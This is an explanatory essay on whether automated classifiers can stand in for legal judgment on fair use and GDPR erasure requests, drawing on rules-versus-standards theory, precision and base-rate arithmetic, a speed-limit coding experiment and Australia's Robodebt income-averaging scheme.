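# Can a classifier stand in for legal judgment on privacy and copyright requests?

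## What copyright and privacy law ask, and what a classifier answers

Copyright law gives authors, and the companies that hold their rights, control over who may copy and show their works. Data protection law, the main branch of European privacy law, gives people some control over what others do with information about them. Both kinds of right have exceptions, many of which depend on context, such as why somebody copied a passage or how much an old news story still matters to the public. Online platforms, search engines and AI systems receive far more requests involving these rights than lawyers could answer one by one. Some are legal demands to remove, delist or erase something. Others come from users who ask an AI system for copyrighted text or personal information. Companies therefore use classifiers to sort the requests, and often the material itself. A classifier is software that assigns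 an input to one of a fixed set of categories, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. How far its output can stand in for a lawyer's judgment depends on which facts decide the legal question and how many of them the software receives.

### Two requests

Suppose a film studio asks a video platform to remove a review in which the reviewer talks for twelve minutes and shows ninety seconds of the studio's film. Software can establish from the file alone that the ninety seconds come from the film. The reviewer's words, also in the file, are evidence of whether she is criticising the scene or just decorating her video with it, but using that evidence requires understanding what she says. The platform's accounts, not the file, show whether she earns advertising money from the review. If the studio once gave her a licence, it is in a contract that the platform has probably never seen. The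 file also can't show whether people watch the review instead of paying for the film, because that is a fact about the market.

Suppose a man asks a search engine to delist a newspaper report of his old conviction. Delisting removes a page from search results for a person's name but leaves the page online. The report gives a name, an offence, a court and a date. It does not show whether the requester is the man it names, whether an appeal court later quashed the conviction, or what he does now. An old fraud conviction matters more if he is standing for town treasurer than if he has retired. He may supply some of these facts, but he has a stake in the outcome and the search engine has few ways to check them.

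### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule's content is fixed by the lawmaker in advance, such as a speed limit of 90 km/h. A standard, such as "drive reasonably", is given its content by a judge or official who applies it to the facts. The law professor Justin Hughes describes a real standard in *The Sub Rosa Rules of Copyright Fair Use* (2022). From 1995 to 1998, Montana required drivers to keep to a speed that was "reasonable and proper" given traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the slope and surface of the road and the view ahead. The state's supreme court then held the provision unconstitutionally vague, at least for criminal prosecutions.

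A radar gun reading is enough to show that someone drove faster than 90 km/h, but under Montana's standard it would have been one of half a dozen relevant facts. Hughes adds that rules and standards are the ends of a spectrum and that most law mixes them. Whether lawmakers should prefer rules or standards is an old dispute. For software, the practical difference is how many facts someone has to examine before deciding.

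### Fair use

Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works, and it sits far towards the standard end. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights* provision, 17 U.S.C. § 107, mentions purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and then requires courts to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
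2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part is in relation to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the work's potential market or value.

Henderson, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models and Fair Use*, explain how the fair use factors work in practice. Under the first factor, courts give great weight to whether a use is transformative, which roughly means that it gives the original a new purpose. Empirical studies of the case law have found this to be the most decisive consideration. The second factor favours copying from factual works over copying from creative ones. Every factor plays some part, but how they interact is not always clear.

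In the film review example, the first factor probably helps the reviewer, because when Congress wrote fair use into statute in 1976, the House committee's report listed quoting excerpts in a review among its examples. The second leans towards the studio, since a feature film is a creative work. The clip's length is the most measurable fact in the dispute, but it settles only half of the third factor. Software can calculate that ninety seconds is just over 1% of a two-hour film, but it would need some grasp of the plot to notice that the clip gives away the ending. The fourth factor depends on the market.

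The committee thought that "no generally applicable definition is possible" and left courts to decide case by case. But its report also printed numerical limits on classroom copying, negotiated by groups representing educators, authors and publishers. A teacher may hand out a complete poem of under 250 words, a complete article of under 2,500 words, or a prose excerpt of up to 1,000 words or 10% of the work, whichever is less, though the limit for an excerpt is never below 500 words. Teachers may do this at most nine times per course in a term.

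A program could count all of that. But the parties described their figures as a minimum, so a teacher who exceeds them may still be within fair use. The parties also required spontaneity, which is a standard rather than a numerical limit: the idea of using the text must have come so close to the lesson that waiting for permission would be unreasonable. The agreement applies to books and periodicals and does not cover film clips.

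Length is a proxy in such cases, a measurable feature used in place of the legal question. People releasing copyrighted text have often relied on it. Henderson and colleagues describe "rough guesses" at what fair use allows, with one project publishing runs of five words, another runs of eleven, and Google Books showing several pages.

### Lawful bases and the right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Official Journal of the European Union (2016) sets out in full, starts from the opposite presumption. It governs personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person (a definition with disputed edges). An organisation that decides why and how to use such data is a "controller", and under Article 6 it needs at least one of six lawful bases:

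- the person has consented;
- the processing is necessary for a contract with the person;
- it is necessary to comply with a legal obligation;
- it is necessary to protect someone's vital interests;
- it is necessary for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority;
- it is necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests or fundamental rights override them.

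Five of the six lawful bases contain the word "necessary", which calls for a judgment about alternatives. The sixth, consent, also requires judgment. Software can look up a company's record of consent, but under Article 7 it also matters whether the person consented freely, for instance whether the company withheld a service until they agreed to processing that the service did not need.

The search engine has neither a contract with the convicted man nor his consent, so the sixth basis is the natural one for it to rely on. EU Law Analysis' *Latest updates on legitimate interest* (2024) sets out the test that European regulators apply, drawing on their guidelines and a court case about a Dutch tennis association. Three conditions must all be met: the controller or a third party is pursuing a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the person's interests, rights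 and freedoms do not take precedence over it. The third condition requires weighing one party's interests against another's, and a web page contains no measure for comparing them.

Article 17 then gives people a right to erasure. It applies where

- the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose;
- the person withdraws consent and no other basis remains;
- the person objects and the controller has no overriding grounds;
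- the processing was unlawful;
- a law requires erasure; or
- an online service collected the data from a child.

The right to erasure does not apply to the extent that the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, legal claims, or archiving, research and statistics that erasure would seriously impair. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied these grounds and exceptions to search engines in *Guidelines 5/2019* (2019).

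The man would most likely argue that the report has served its purpose, or object under Article 21. If he objects, the burden shifts to the search engine to demonstrate "compelling legitimate grounds" that override his interests. It would point to the public's freedom of information. Article 10 also puts special restrictions on data about criminal convictions. No feature of the page settles these questions, although some of the relevant facts, such as the date of the conviction, appear on it.

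The EU is revising the GDPR. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed on their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they also support changes to how organisations respond to "unfounded or excessive" requests. Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot begin until it has its own position, so the 2016 wording of these provisions still applies.

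### Where the law is already rule-like

Both fields also contain many rules. Under 17 U.S.C. § 302, copyright in works created since 1978 lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. For works made for hire, which include most studio films, the term is generally 95 years from first publication, so a film released in 1990 stays in copyright through 2085. Hughes describes fair use as a standard in "a herd of rules", including narrow exceptions for libraries, architectural works and blind readers.

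Under the GDPR, a child can consent alone to an online service's use of their data from age 16, or from as young as 13 where national law allows it. A controller has one month to answer an erasure request and can extend that by two more. If someone objects to direct marketing, the company must stop using their data for it, without weighing its interests against theirs.

Provisions like these hardly need a classifier, because a program can do the arithmetic if it has the right dates. A clear rule removes the need for judgment about what the law requires, but the facts still have to be established. A novel's text does not reveal when its author died, and a child can enter a false birthday.

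### How a classifier reaches its output

Developers usually build a classifier from labelled examples, which are past items that people have put in the category they consider correct. The software represents each item by measurable properties called features. For a video, these might be the length of the longest borrowed clip, the share of the running time it fills, and whether anyone speaks over it. In a simple design, training adjusts the weight given to each feature until the examples labelled "infringing" tend to receive high scores and the others low ones. A large neural network learns its own features from the raw pixels or words, and a language model can sort items using written instructions, without any training for the task. In each case, the output is one of the categories the developers defined.

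Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and the developers set the threshold at 0.8, so the software flags every upload that scores 0.8 or more and lets the rest through. A false positive is a lawful item or request that the classifier treats as unlawful, like the film review if the platform wrongly blocks it. A false negative is an unlawful item or request that it lets through. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but adds false negatives. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding which mistake is worse, and that decision can't be derived from the training data.

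Two measures describe the result: precision, the share of flagged items that are unlawful, and recall, the share of unlawful items that the classifier flags.

Both measures depend on correct labels. If the labels come from a platform's own past removals, the classifier learns to predict removals, including the mistaken ones, and a high test score means that its predictions match the moderators' decisions. Courts rule on very few fair use disputes compared with the number of videos people upload, so there are almost no authoritative labels for the contested cases.

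How much this matters depends on which of at least three tasks the classifier performs. *Matching* a file means comparing it with a reference copy, for example to find out whether ninety seconds of a video come from a particular film. The result can be checked against the film itself. *Detecting a type of content* means recognising, for example, that a video is a review or that a page links a named person to a crime. People can label such things with fair but imperfect agreement. *Deciding legal status* means concluding that the review infringes copyright or that the search engine must delist the page, and the labels for this task are themselves legal judgments. A system can be excellent at matching and have no information about legality, because a pirate and a reviewer may both have copied the same ninety seconds.

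### What 95% accuracy means when infringement is rare

Accuracy figures can mislead even when every test case is labelled correctly. If 1% of a million uploads infringe copyright, and a classifier is right 95% of the time on both infringing and lawful uploads, it will flag 9,500 infringing uploads and 49,500 lawful ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringing | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
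| Lawful | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 95%. Precision is 9,500 divided by 59,000, or about 16%, so roughly five flags in six fall on lawful uploads. The cause is a low base rate, meaning that few of the uploads infringe. Lawful uploads outnumber infringing ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of them produces far more flags than correctly flagging 95% of the infringing ones. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because software that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

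Raising the threshold makes a larger share of flags correct but lets more infringing uploads through. Suppose it cuts the error rate on lawful uploads from 5% to 0.5% and lowers recall from 95% to 70%. The classifier now flags 7,000 infringing and 4,950 lawful uploads, so precision rises to about 59%, but it misses 3,000 infringing uploads instead of 500. To make nine in ten flags correct while keeping recall at 95%, the developers would have to reduce the error rate on lawful uploads to about one in 940.

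Precision also depends on where a company uses the classifier. If the company runs it only on uploads that a rightsholder has complained about, and half of those infringe, the same error rates give a precision of 95%. The real figure is probably lower, because error rates measured on ordinary uploads are a poor guide to error rates on uploads that attract complaints. Most ordinary uploads contain nobody else's film and are easy to clear, while the lawful videos that attract complaints will include many reviews and parodies, which do contain the rightsholder's material.

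## The dispute over turning legal standards into rules

When developers choose a classifier's features and set its threshold at, say, 0.8, they decide in advance what will count as infringing on their platform. A legislature does the same when it replaces "drive reasonably" with a speed limit of 90 km/h. Lawyers were arguing about when to replace standards with rules long before platforms used classifiers, and both sides of the dispute over automation draw on those older arguments.

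### The price of a rule

The usual economic account comes from Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule typically costs more to create than a standard, because lawmakers have to work out the answer before any case arises. But a standard typically costs more to use, because each person who acts under it and each official who applies it has to work out the answer again. Which is cheaper overall depends largely on how often the question comes up.

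Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs 1,000,000 to write and 1 per case to apply, while a standard costs 100,000 to write and 10 per case. The rule costs 900,000 more to write but saves 9 per case, so the two break even at 100,000 cases. After a million cases, the rule has cost about a fifth as much as the standard. On these figures, a platform that handles millions of uploads should prefer rules.

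That comparison leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose that officials get an extra 2% of cases wrong under the rule, and that each mistake costs somebody 500. This adds an average of 10 per case, so the rule now costs 11 per case and the standard costs 10. Since the rule also costs more to write, it is more expensive overall no matter how many cases there are.

| | Cost to write | Cost per case | Total after 100,000 cases | Total after 1,000,000 cases |
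|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100,000 | 10 | 1,100,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Rule, no extra mistakes | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Rule, 1% extra mistakes | 1,000,000 | 6 | 1,600,000 | 7,000,000 |
| Rule, 2% extra mistakes | 1,000,000 | 11 | 2,100,000 | 12,000,000 |

With 1% extra mistakes, the rule still becomes cheaper overall after 225,000 cases. At 1.8%, the extra mistakes cost as much as the rule saves, 9 per case, so at that rate or above the rule never becomes cheaper.

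Whether a rule is worth writing depends on how many similar cases it would cover. Kaplow gives the example of negligence law, which covers a huge variety of accidents, many of them rare, so writing a rule for each would be a waste. A video platform receives many uploads, but any particular kind of borrowing from copyrighted work may still be rare.

Kaplow also argues that a rule may guide people better than a standard, because they can look up a rule before they act, while a standard's content is decided afterwards. He adds that both rules and standards can be simple or complex. A speed limit that varied with rain, traffic and the state of the brakes would still be a rule if lawmakers had set all the values in advance. Drivers could hardly memorise such a rule, but a computer could apply it easily.

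### No vehicles in the park

The economic account assumes that lawmakers could write down the right answer if they spent enough. In the late 1950s, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated whether this is possible, using the example of a rule banning vehicles from a public park.

A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought careful drafting could not remove all such doubts. He called this uncertainty in general words open texture. A word has a core of settled cases, surrounded by a "penumbra" of unsettled ones. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts. They also haven't decided how much they value quiet in the park compared with a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, and they probably won't until a child brings one and an official has to choose between the two.

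Fuller replied that purpose matters even in the core. He imagined residents who want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle on any definition, but it is far from obvious that the ban applies to it. His other example was a rule against sleeping in a railway station. A passenger who nods off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning has broken the rule as written, but a man who has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow and is still awake has not.

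Defenders of Hart answer that the truck shows a clear rule giving a bad result, which is different from an unclear rule. They add that rules are useful partly because officials apply them without reopening the question of purpose each time. (Researchers have since run experiments on how people and language models handle such conflicts.)

The disagreement has practical consequences for software. If the hard cases lie in Hart's penumbra, a classifier can decide the core cases and pass the rest to a person. Its scores will help to identify the hard cases, because unusual objects tend to score somewhere in the middle. But Fuller's truck would score close to 1, and so would the reviewer's ninety seconds of film, which match the studio's copy exactly. These scores would reflect only that the truck is a vehicle and that the film was copied, which nobody disputes, so they would not flag either case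 for a person to review.

The legal theorist Frederick Schauer, whom Hughes cites on the debate, distinguishes laws with a clear core from laws that are penumbra "all the way through", and fair use looks like the second kind.

### Rules that courts have already made

Hughes argues that courts have nevertheless been creating rule-like exceptions within fair use for decades. His clearest example is parody. Since the Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, a court that accepts a work as a parody of the original lets it copy more than usual, gives little weight to the original's creativity, and presumes that the parody does no relevant harm to the original's market. Most of the argument is then about whether the work is a parody.

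He finds similar exceptions for making copies that blind people can read, using a work as evidence in a lawsuit, copying software to build compatible products, and copying whole works into a searchable database that doesn't replace them. Each exception specifies a kind of work, user or activity, much as a statute would. Courts do not announce these exceptions as rules, because the Supreme Court said in *Campbell* that fair use is "not to be simplified with bright-line rules".

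This weakens the claim that fair use is too vague to automate, but less than it first appears. Hughes himself says that many fair use decisions remain one-off balancing exercises, and his exceptions are rules for lawyers, who can recognise a parody. A parody comments on the work it borrows from, while a satire borrows the work to comment on something else. A federal appeals court classed a book about the O. J. Simpson murder trial, written in the style of Dr. Seuss, as satire. To draw the same distinction, software would have to understand what the book's humour was aimed at.

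Identifying the right category also doesn't guarantee the right result. Hughes reports that in Barton Beebe's study of fair use opinions, the defence succeeded in 78% of news-reporting cases and 62% of cases with a critical purpose. A classifier that recognised news reporting perfectly and always cleared it would have disagreed with the judges in 22% of the news-reporting cases. Disputes that reach judgment are probably harder than the average upload, so this figure doesn't apply to a platform.

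### Putting the rules into software

Elkin-Koren (2017), in *Fair Use by Design*, proposes building fair use into the systems that detect and remove copies. She argues that where software removes material and hardly anybody goes to court, a defence that only judges consider protects almost no one. She suggests features a program could check, but each has an obvious weakness.

| Fair use factor | What the program could check | Where it could go wrong |
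|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | A .edu or .gov web address; the uploader's own tag, such as "educational"; the presence of advertisements | A student posts a whole film from a university address; a critic earns advertising money |
| Amount taken | Similarity to the original of less than 10% | The clip gives away the ending |
| Effect on the market | Whether the use is commercial | A free copy of the whole film replaces ticket sales |

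German law now also contains numerical limits of this kind, in the form of length thresholds for uploads. Elkin-Koren accepts that hand-written instructions may be too rigid, especially for deciding whether a use is transformative, and expects more from machine learning on past decisions. The system would estimate the probability of fair use, and people would review the inconclusive cases. Courts would decide whether the system as a whole was reasonable, rather than whether one video is fair use. They could, for example, set an acceptable error rate measured against their own decisions. She leaves open what score would justify a removal. A 0% chance of fair use is an easy case, but the law does not yet settle what should happen at 34% or 69%.

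Her two-stage review would work well for cases in Hart's penumbra, where it is unclear whether a rule applies. It would not catch errors in cases like Fuller's example of a military truck mounted in a park as a war memorial. A classifier enforcing a ban on vehicles in the park would confidently prohibit the truck, and the human reviewer never sees decisions the classifier is confident about.

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect technology to make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into simple commands, or "micro-directives", for every situation. Under Montana's old "reasonable and proper" speed law, a micro-directive might be a speed limit on the dashboard that drops when it starts to rain. The driver would have a clear limit, as under a rule, that still adjusts to conditions,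 as a standard does. In Kaplow's terms, machines would make complex rules easy to write, and the added complexity would remove most of the extra mistakes.

Hart's argument applies directly to a catalogue of all possible scenarios. Casey and Niblett have a good answer to the half about foreseeing facts, which is that a machine can issue its command at the moment of action, when the facts are known. Somebody still has to set the goal, though. A road authority could perhaps specify how much delay it will accept to avoid one injury, but no legislature has specified how many lost ticket sales it will accept to allow a piece of criticism.

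Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that cheap computation might also favour standards. If software makes it easier to find the law and predict how courts will apply it, standards become less uncertain, and they can still evolve as new facts come up. If better prediction cuts the standard's cost in the earlier example from 10 per case to 2, the rule breaks even after 900,000 cases instead of 100,000, even if it causes no extra mistakes.

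### Objections and replies

The law professor Dan Burk has argued against automated fair use since 2001. That year he and Julie Cohen wrote, in a passage that Elkin-Koren quotes, that programming it would take "a bewildering degree of complexity and an impossible level of prescience". The natural reply is that a machine learning system finds patterns in past decisions, so a programmer doesn't need to anticipate every use. Burk wrote his later objections with such systems in mind.

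One objection is that a classifier's score looks neutral, even though somebody chose which decisions to train on, how to describe them, what to count as the market for a film, and how much a given percentage of copying should weigh. Burk argues that the resulting model detects patterns that accompany findings of fair use in the training data, which is not the same as determining that a use is fair. Matthew Sag's study of more than 280 cases, which Elkin-Koren cites in support of learning from cases, found that defendants were more likely to win against an individual than against a corporation. A model could therefore predict outcomes more accurately by favoring corporate plaintiffs, although the plaintiff's identity is not one of the four fair use factors.

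The best reply is that judges are opaque too, as Burk accepts, and are harder to test. An auditor can rerun a thousand cases through software in an afternoon with only the plaintiff's name changed, which nobody could ask a judge to do. The operator would have to allow the test, and it would be fair only if the auditor had enough reliable answers for comparison. Beebe's study covered just over 300 opinions from 1978 to 2005, or about eleven a year.

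Burk's other objection is that people learn to treat the machine's norm as the law. His main evidence, the classroom copying limits of 1976, predates the software. The limits were a negotiated minimum without legal force, yet employers told their staff to stay within them, copyright owners cited them in lawsuits as the boundary of fair use, and some courts accepted that boundary. Software has a similar effect. The creator of a series of online film essays spent about a week privately uploading test clips to see which ones YouTube's matching system flagged, then chose clip lengths, narration and even the order of shots to avoid being flagged.

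Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, describe a related effect when states leave laws unenforced. People learn fairly clearly how far they can go if the law is a rule, but remain unsure and may keep complying if it is a standard. Users who can repeatedly test a classifier's threshold, whether critics or pirates, learn its limits as they would learn a rule's, even when the underlying law is a standard.

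Supporters of automation can reply that the essayist was adapting to software that made no allowance for fair use, and that a rough version of the doctrine would at least have taught a more generous norm. Burk considers and rejects this argument because he expects the rough version to displace the real one. The reply seems stronger where users can still reach somebody who applies the actual law than where the software's decision is final.

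Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, examines negligence law, in which jurors decide whether somebody acted as a reasonably prudent person would. Lawyers disagree about what counts as reasonable. Some equate reasonable conduct with average conduct. Others use a formula named after Judge Learned Hand, under which a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. Still others appeal to social convention or morality.

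Sheppard points out that vague wording, which is supposed to make a standard hard to automate, also helps the people automating it. They can pick the reading that is easiest to code and present it as an interpretation of existing law instead of an amendment. Average conduct is a tempting measure because it takes comparatively little computation. But if most drivers go too fast in fog, their average speed is also too fast. Developers of copyright software face the same temptation to rely on the length of a clip.

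Sheppard himself offers part of the reply, which is that as technology improves, the mainstream readings become easier to automate and the temptation to replace them with simpler ones weakens. Language models have already narrowed the difference in difficulty, because a developer can ask one whether a review comments on the film instead of measuring the clip, though the answer may not be reliable.

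He also objects that replacing jurors with a machine, however accurate, removes a way for citizens to take part in government. The objection is weaker on a platform, where the classifier usually replaces an employee or contractor. It would be as strong as before if courts began to defer to the classifier's output.

### Failures the theory predicts

These arguments suggest five ways in which a classifier that stands in for a legal standard is likely to fail.

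1. Legal facts are missing from the input. A licence, the state of the market or a requester's current job may decide the case without appearing in the file. More training does not help if nobody gives the software these facts. The problem is serious for fair use because, in Beebe's study, judges' findings on market effect correlated almost perfectly with the outcome, and a file reveals very little about its market.

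2. Proxies drift away from the law's purpose. A short clip or a university address may be a fair guide until uploaders learn that it works. Fuller's sleeping passenger shows that a proxy can also fail when nobody is gaming it: he has the feature that the rule names, but he isn't the person it was meant to keep out.

3. Errors fall on people who do not pay for the system. In the cost example, the rule with 2% extra mistakes was the more expensive choice over a million cases. But suppose the platform pays to write and apply the rule, while users bear the 500 for each mistake. The platform then saves 8,100,000 by adopting it, and its users lose 10,000,000.

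4. The law stays frozen at the date of training. Elkin-Koren cites research by Neil Netanel showing that fair use decisions between 1978 and 2010 shifted from a focus on the market to a focus on transformative use. A model trained only on the early cases would have gone on applying the old approach. Retraining helps, but a Supreme Court decision can change the law in a day and is still only one new example among hundreds of old ones.

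5. Fewer contested cases reach the courts, so the law has less to develop from. Hughes recounts how Justice Holmes laid down a rule in 1927 that a driver who could not otherwise be sure a railway crossing was clear had to stop and get out. Justice Cardozo abandoned it in 1934, in a case where a string of boxcars had blocked the driver's view. The correction depended on somebody bringing that case. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, makes a similar point about judges: when the Supreme Court forbids lower courts to turn its standards into rules, it loses their help in refining those standards. Elkin-Koren expects learning systems to keep up by absorbing new rulings, but under her proposal judges would spend more of their time on error rates and less on the individual disputes that produce such rulings.

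## Speed limits and welfare debts: coding laws that look simple

Programmers have made mistakes in coding both speed limits and welfare payment formulas, for different reasons. These rules seem to need only arithmetic, unlike fair use or the GDPR's balancing tests.

### Fifty-two programs for one commute

Lisa Shay of West Point, the US military academy, and three colleagues tested how programmers turn a speed limit into code in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper they presented at Stanford in April 2013. They took speed data from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute and compiled a file of speed limits by hand. The programmers were third-year computer science students at the academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks to write code that would find violations and issue mock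 tickets. The researchers asked one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. A third group worked from a detailed written specification checked by a computer scientist and an attorney.

*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, reports that the 52 programmers worked separately and wrote programs that issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Students in the letter-of-the-law group in particular found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

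The programmers all had the same speeds and limits, so measurement error can't explain the spread. They differed over questions that a speeding law leaves open: how far above the limit a driver could go without a ticket, whether a run of consecutive readings was one offence or many, and whether it mattered how long the speeding lasted.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. The limit is 55 mph and the car records its speed once a second. The driver goes 57 mph for sixty seconds, slows to 55 for five seconds behind a truck, then goes 63 for thirty seconds.

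| What the programmer treats as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit | 90 |
| Every unbroken run of readings above the limit | 2 |
| The same, but a dip of under ten seconds does not end the run | 1 |
| Every unbroken run more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
| Every unbroken run above the limit that lasts at least 45 seconds | 1 |
| Every unbroken run more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

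All six programs compare the speed with the limit correctly. The program with the 5 mph tolerance and the one with the 45-second minimum each issue one ticket, but for different stretches of driving.

Police officers face the same gaps in the law, but the gaps rarely cause trouble. An officer with a radar gun typically takes one reading and writes one ticket, and most officers ignore the first 5 to 10 mph over the limit. With continuous recording, somebody has to decide when one offence ends and the next begins. Continuous recording also picks up speeding that the driver could hardly have prevented. For example, the Prius went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to it.

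Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own code. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. The researchers warned governments not to leave such details to outside contractors, because somebody with real rule-making authority should settle them.

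The experiment used one car, one commute and students with no legal training. A professional team would probably have asked its client more questions, but programmers can only ask about the choices they notice. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes earlier work that coded housing benefit rules in Catala, a programming language designed for turning statutes into code. Finding the interpretive "micro-choices" in the coded rules took legal analysis and interviews. Comparing the outputs of two programs reveals a choice only if their programmers chose differently.

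### A year's income divided by 26

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's financial regulator, APRA.

The amount a person could receive each fortnight depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The department compared the earnings recipients reported with the tax office's figure for the whole year. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no payslips or other evidence, the department spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings.

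In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A casual warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights from July to December and claims no benefit. In January her shifts stop. She earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights, reports this truthfully and receives $500 each fortnight. Her income for the tax year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

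| January to June | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $5,850 |

She owes nothing but gets a demand for $5,850, even though the tax office's figure and the division are both correct. Averaging can also hide a real debt. Someone who earns $200 every second fortnight and never reports it is overpaid $650 over a year. Their average income is $100 a fortnight, which is too low to reduce the benefit, so the calculation shows no debt.

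Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He also found averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies that Australian governments had developed since the 1980s.

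### How the scheme ended

Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. That is roughly A$4,000 per person. The government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal reviewing government decisions also rejected income averaging in many cases while the scheme was running. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department kept averaging everyone else's income.

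In November 2019 the Federal Court, with the government's consent, declared one woman's averaged debt invalid. The same month the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement of a class action, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government also reduced to zero every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging. Some of the people affected may have been overpaid, but averaging could not show which ones.

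The royal commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage the prime minister quoted when he released the report (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she described averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable" and said she was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. She found remarkably little official interest in whether the scheme was legal.

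The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It recommended referring several people for criminal prosecution or civil action, according to the Goulburn Post. The extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) also include harsh criticism of two watchdogs, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner.

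The victims' lawyers went back to court because the first settlement did not account for what the commission later uncovered. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million on 23 June 2026, the largest class action settlement in Australian history. About 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. The total cost to the government now exceeds A$2.4 billion, more than it demanded from recipients.

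In September 2026 parliament passed a bill (tracked in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026) that exempts the payments from income tests, so compensation for wrongly calculated benefits won't reduce anybody's benefits. The company that financed the class action has appealed over its share, according to *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026).

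### A hidden choice and a substituted fact

The speeding programs disagreed because the law left questions open and every programmer had to make hidden interpretive choices, knowingly or not. Robodebt's central problem was instead its use of a proxy. The law was clear that earnings in each fortnight counted, but the department did not have those figures, so it used the annual figure.

The programmers who coded the speed limit already had the car's speed throughout the trip, so more data would not have helped them. They needed a decision from someone entitled to make it. The warehouse worker's case can be settled by checking her payslips, without a new interpretation of the law.

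The two problems also need different tests. Giving 52 programmers the same data exposed the hidden choices because the programmers chose differently. If the department had asked 52 programmers to average the worker's income, all 52 programs would have produced a debt of $5,850. An auditor could not have found the error by comparing the programs with each other or with their specification, only by checking them against the worker's actual fortnightly pay.

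Copyright software can have both problems. If the film reviewer's ninety seconds are split into three thirty-second clips, somebody has to decide whether the software measures them separately or together. A lawyer could settle that in advance. But treating any short clip as fair replaces the legal question with a test of length.

Enforcing a substitute for a rule can be legitimate if the body that makes the rule adopts the substitute. *Inside Baseball* (2026) identifies a deliberate gap between baseball's clear strike-zone rule and the automated system that calls balls and strikes. The traditional zone depends on the position of the batter's shoulders and knees, while the automated zone uses fixed percentages of the batter's height. A league can make that change because it writes its own rules, but the Department of Human Services had no power to rewrite Australian benefits law, and a video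 platform has no power to rewrite fair use.

### Was automation to blame?

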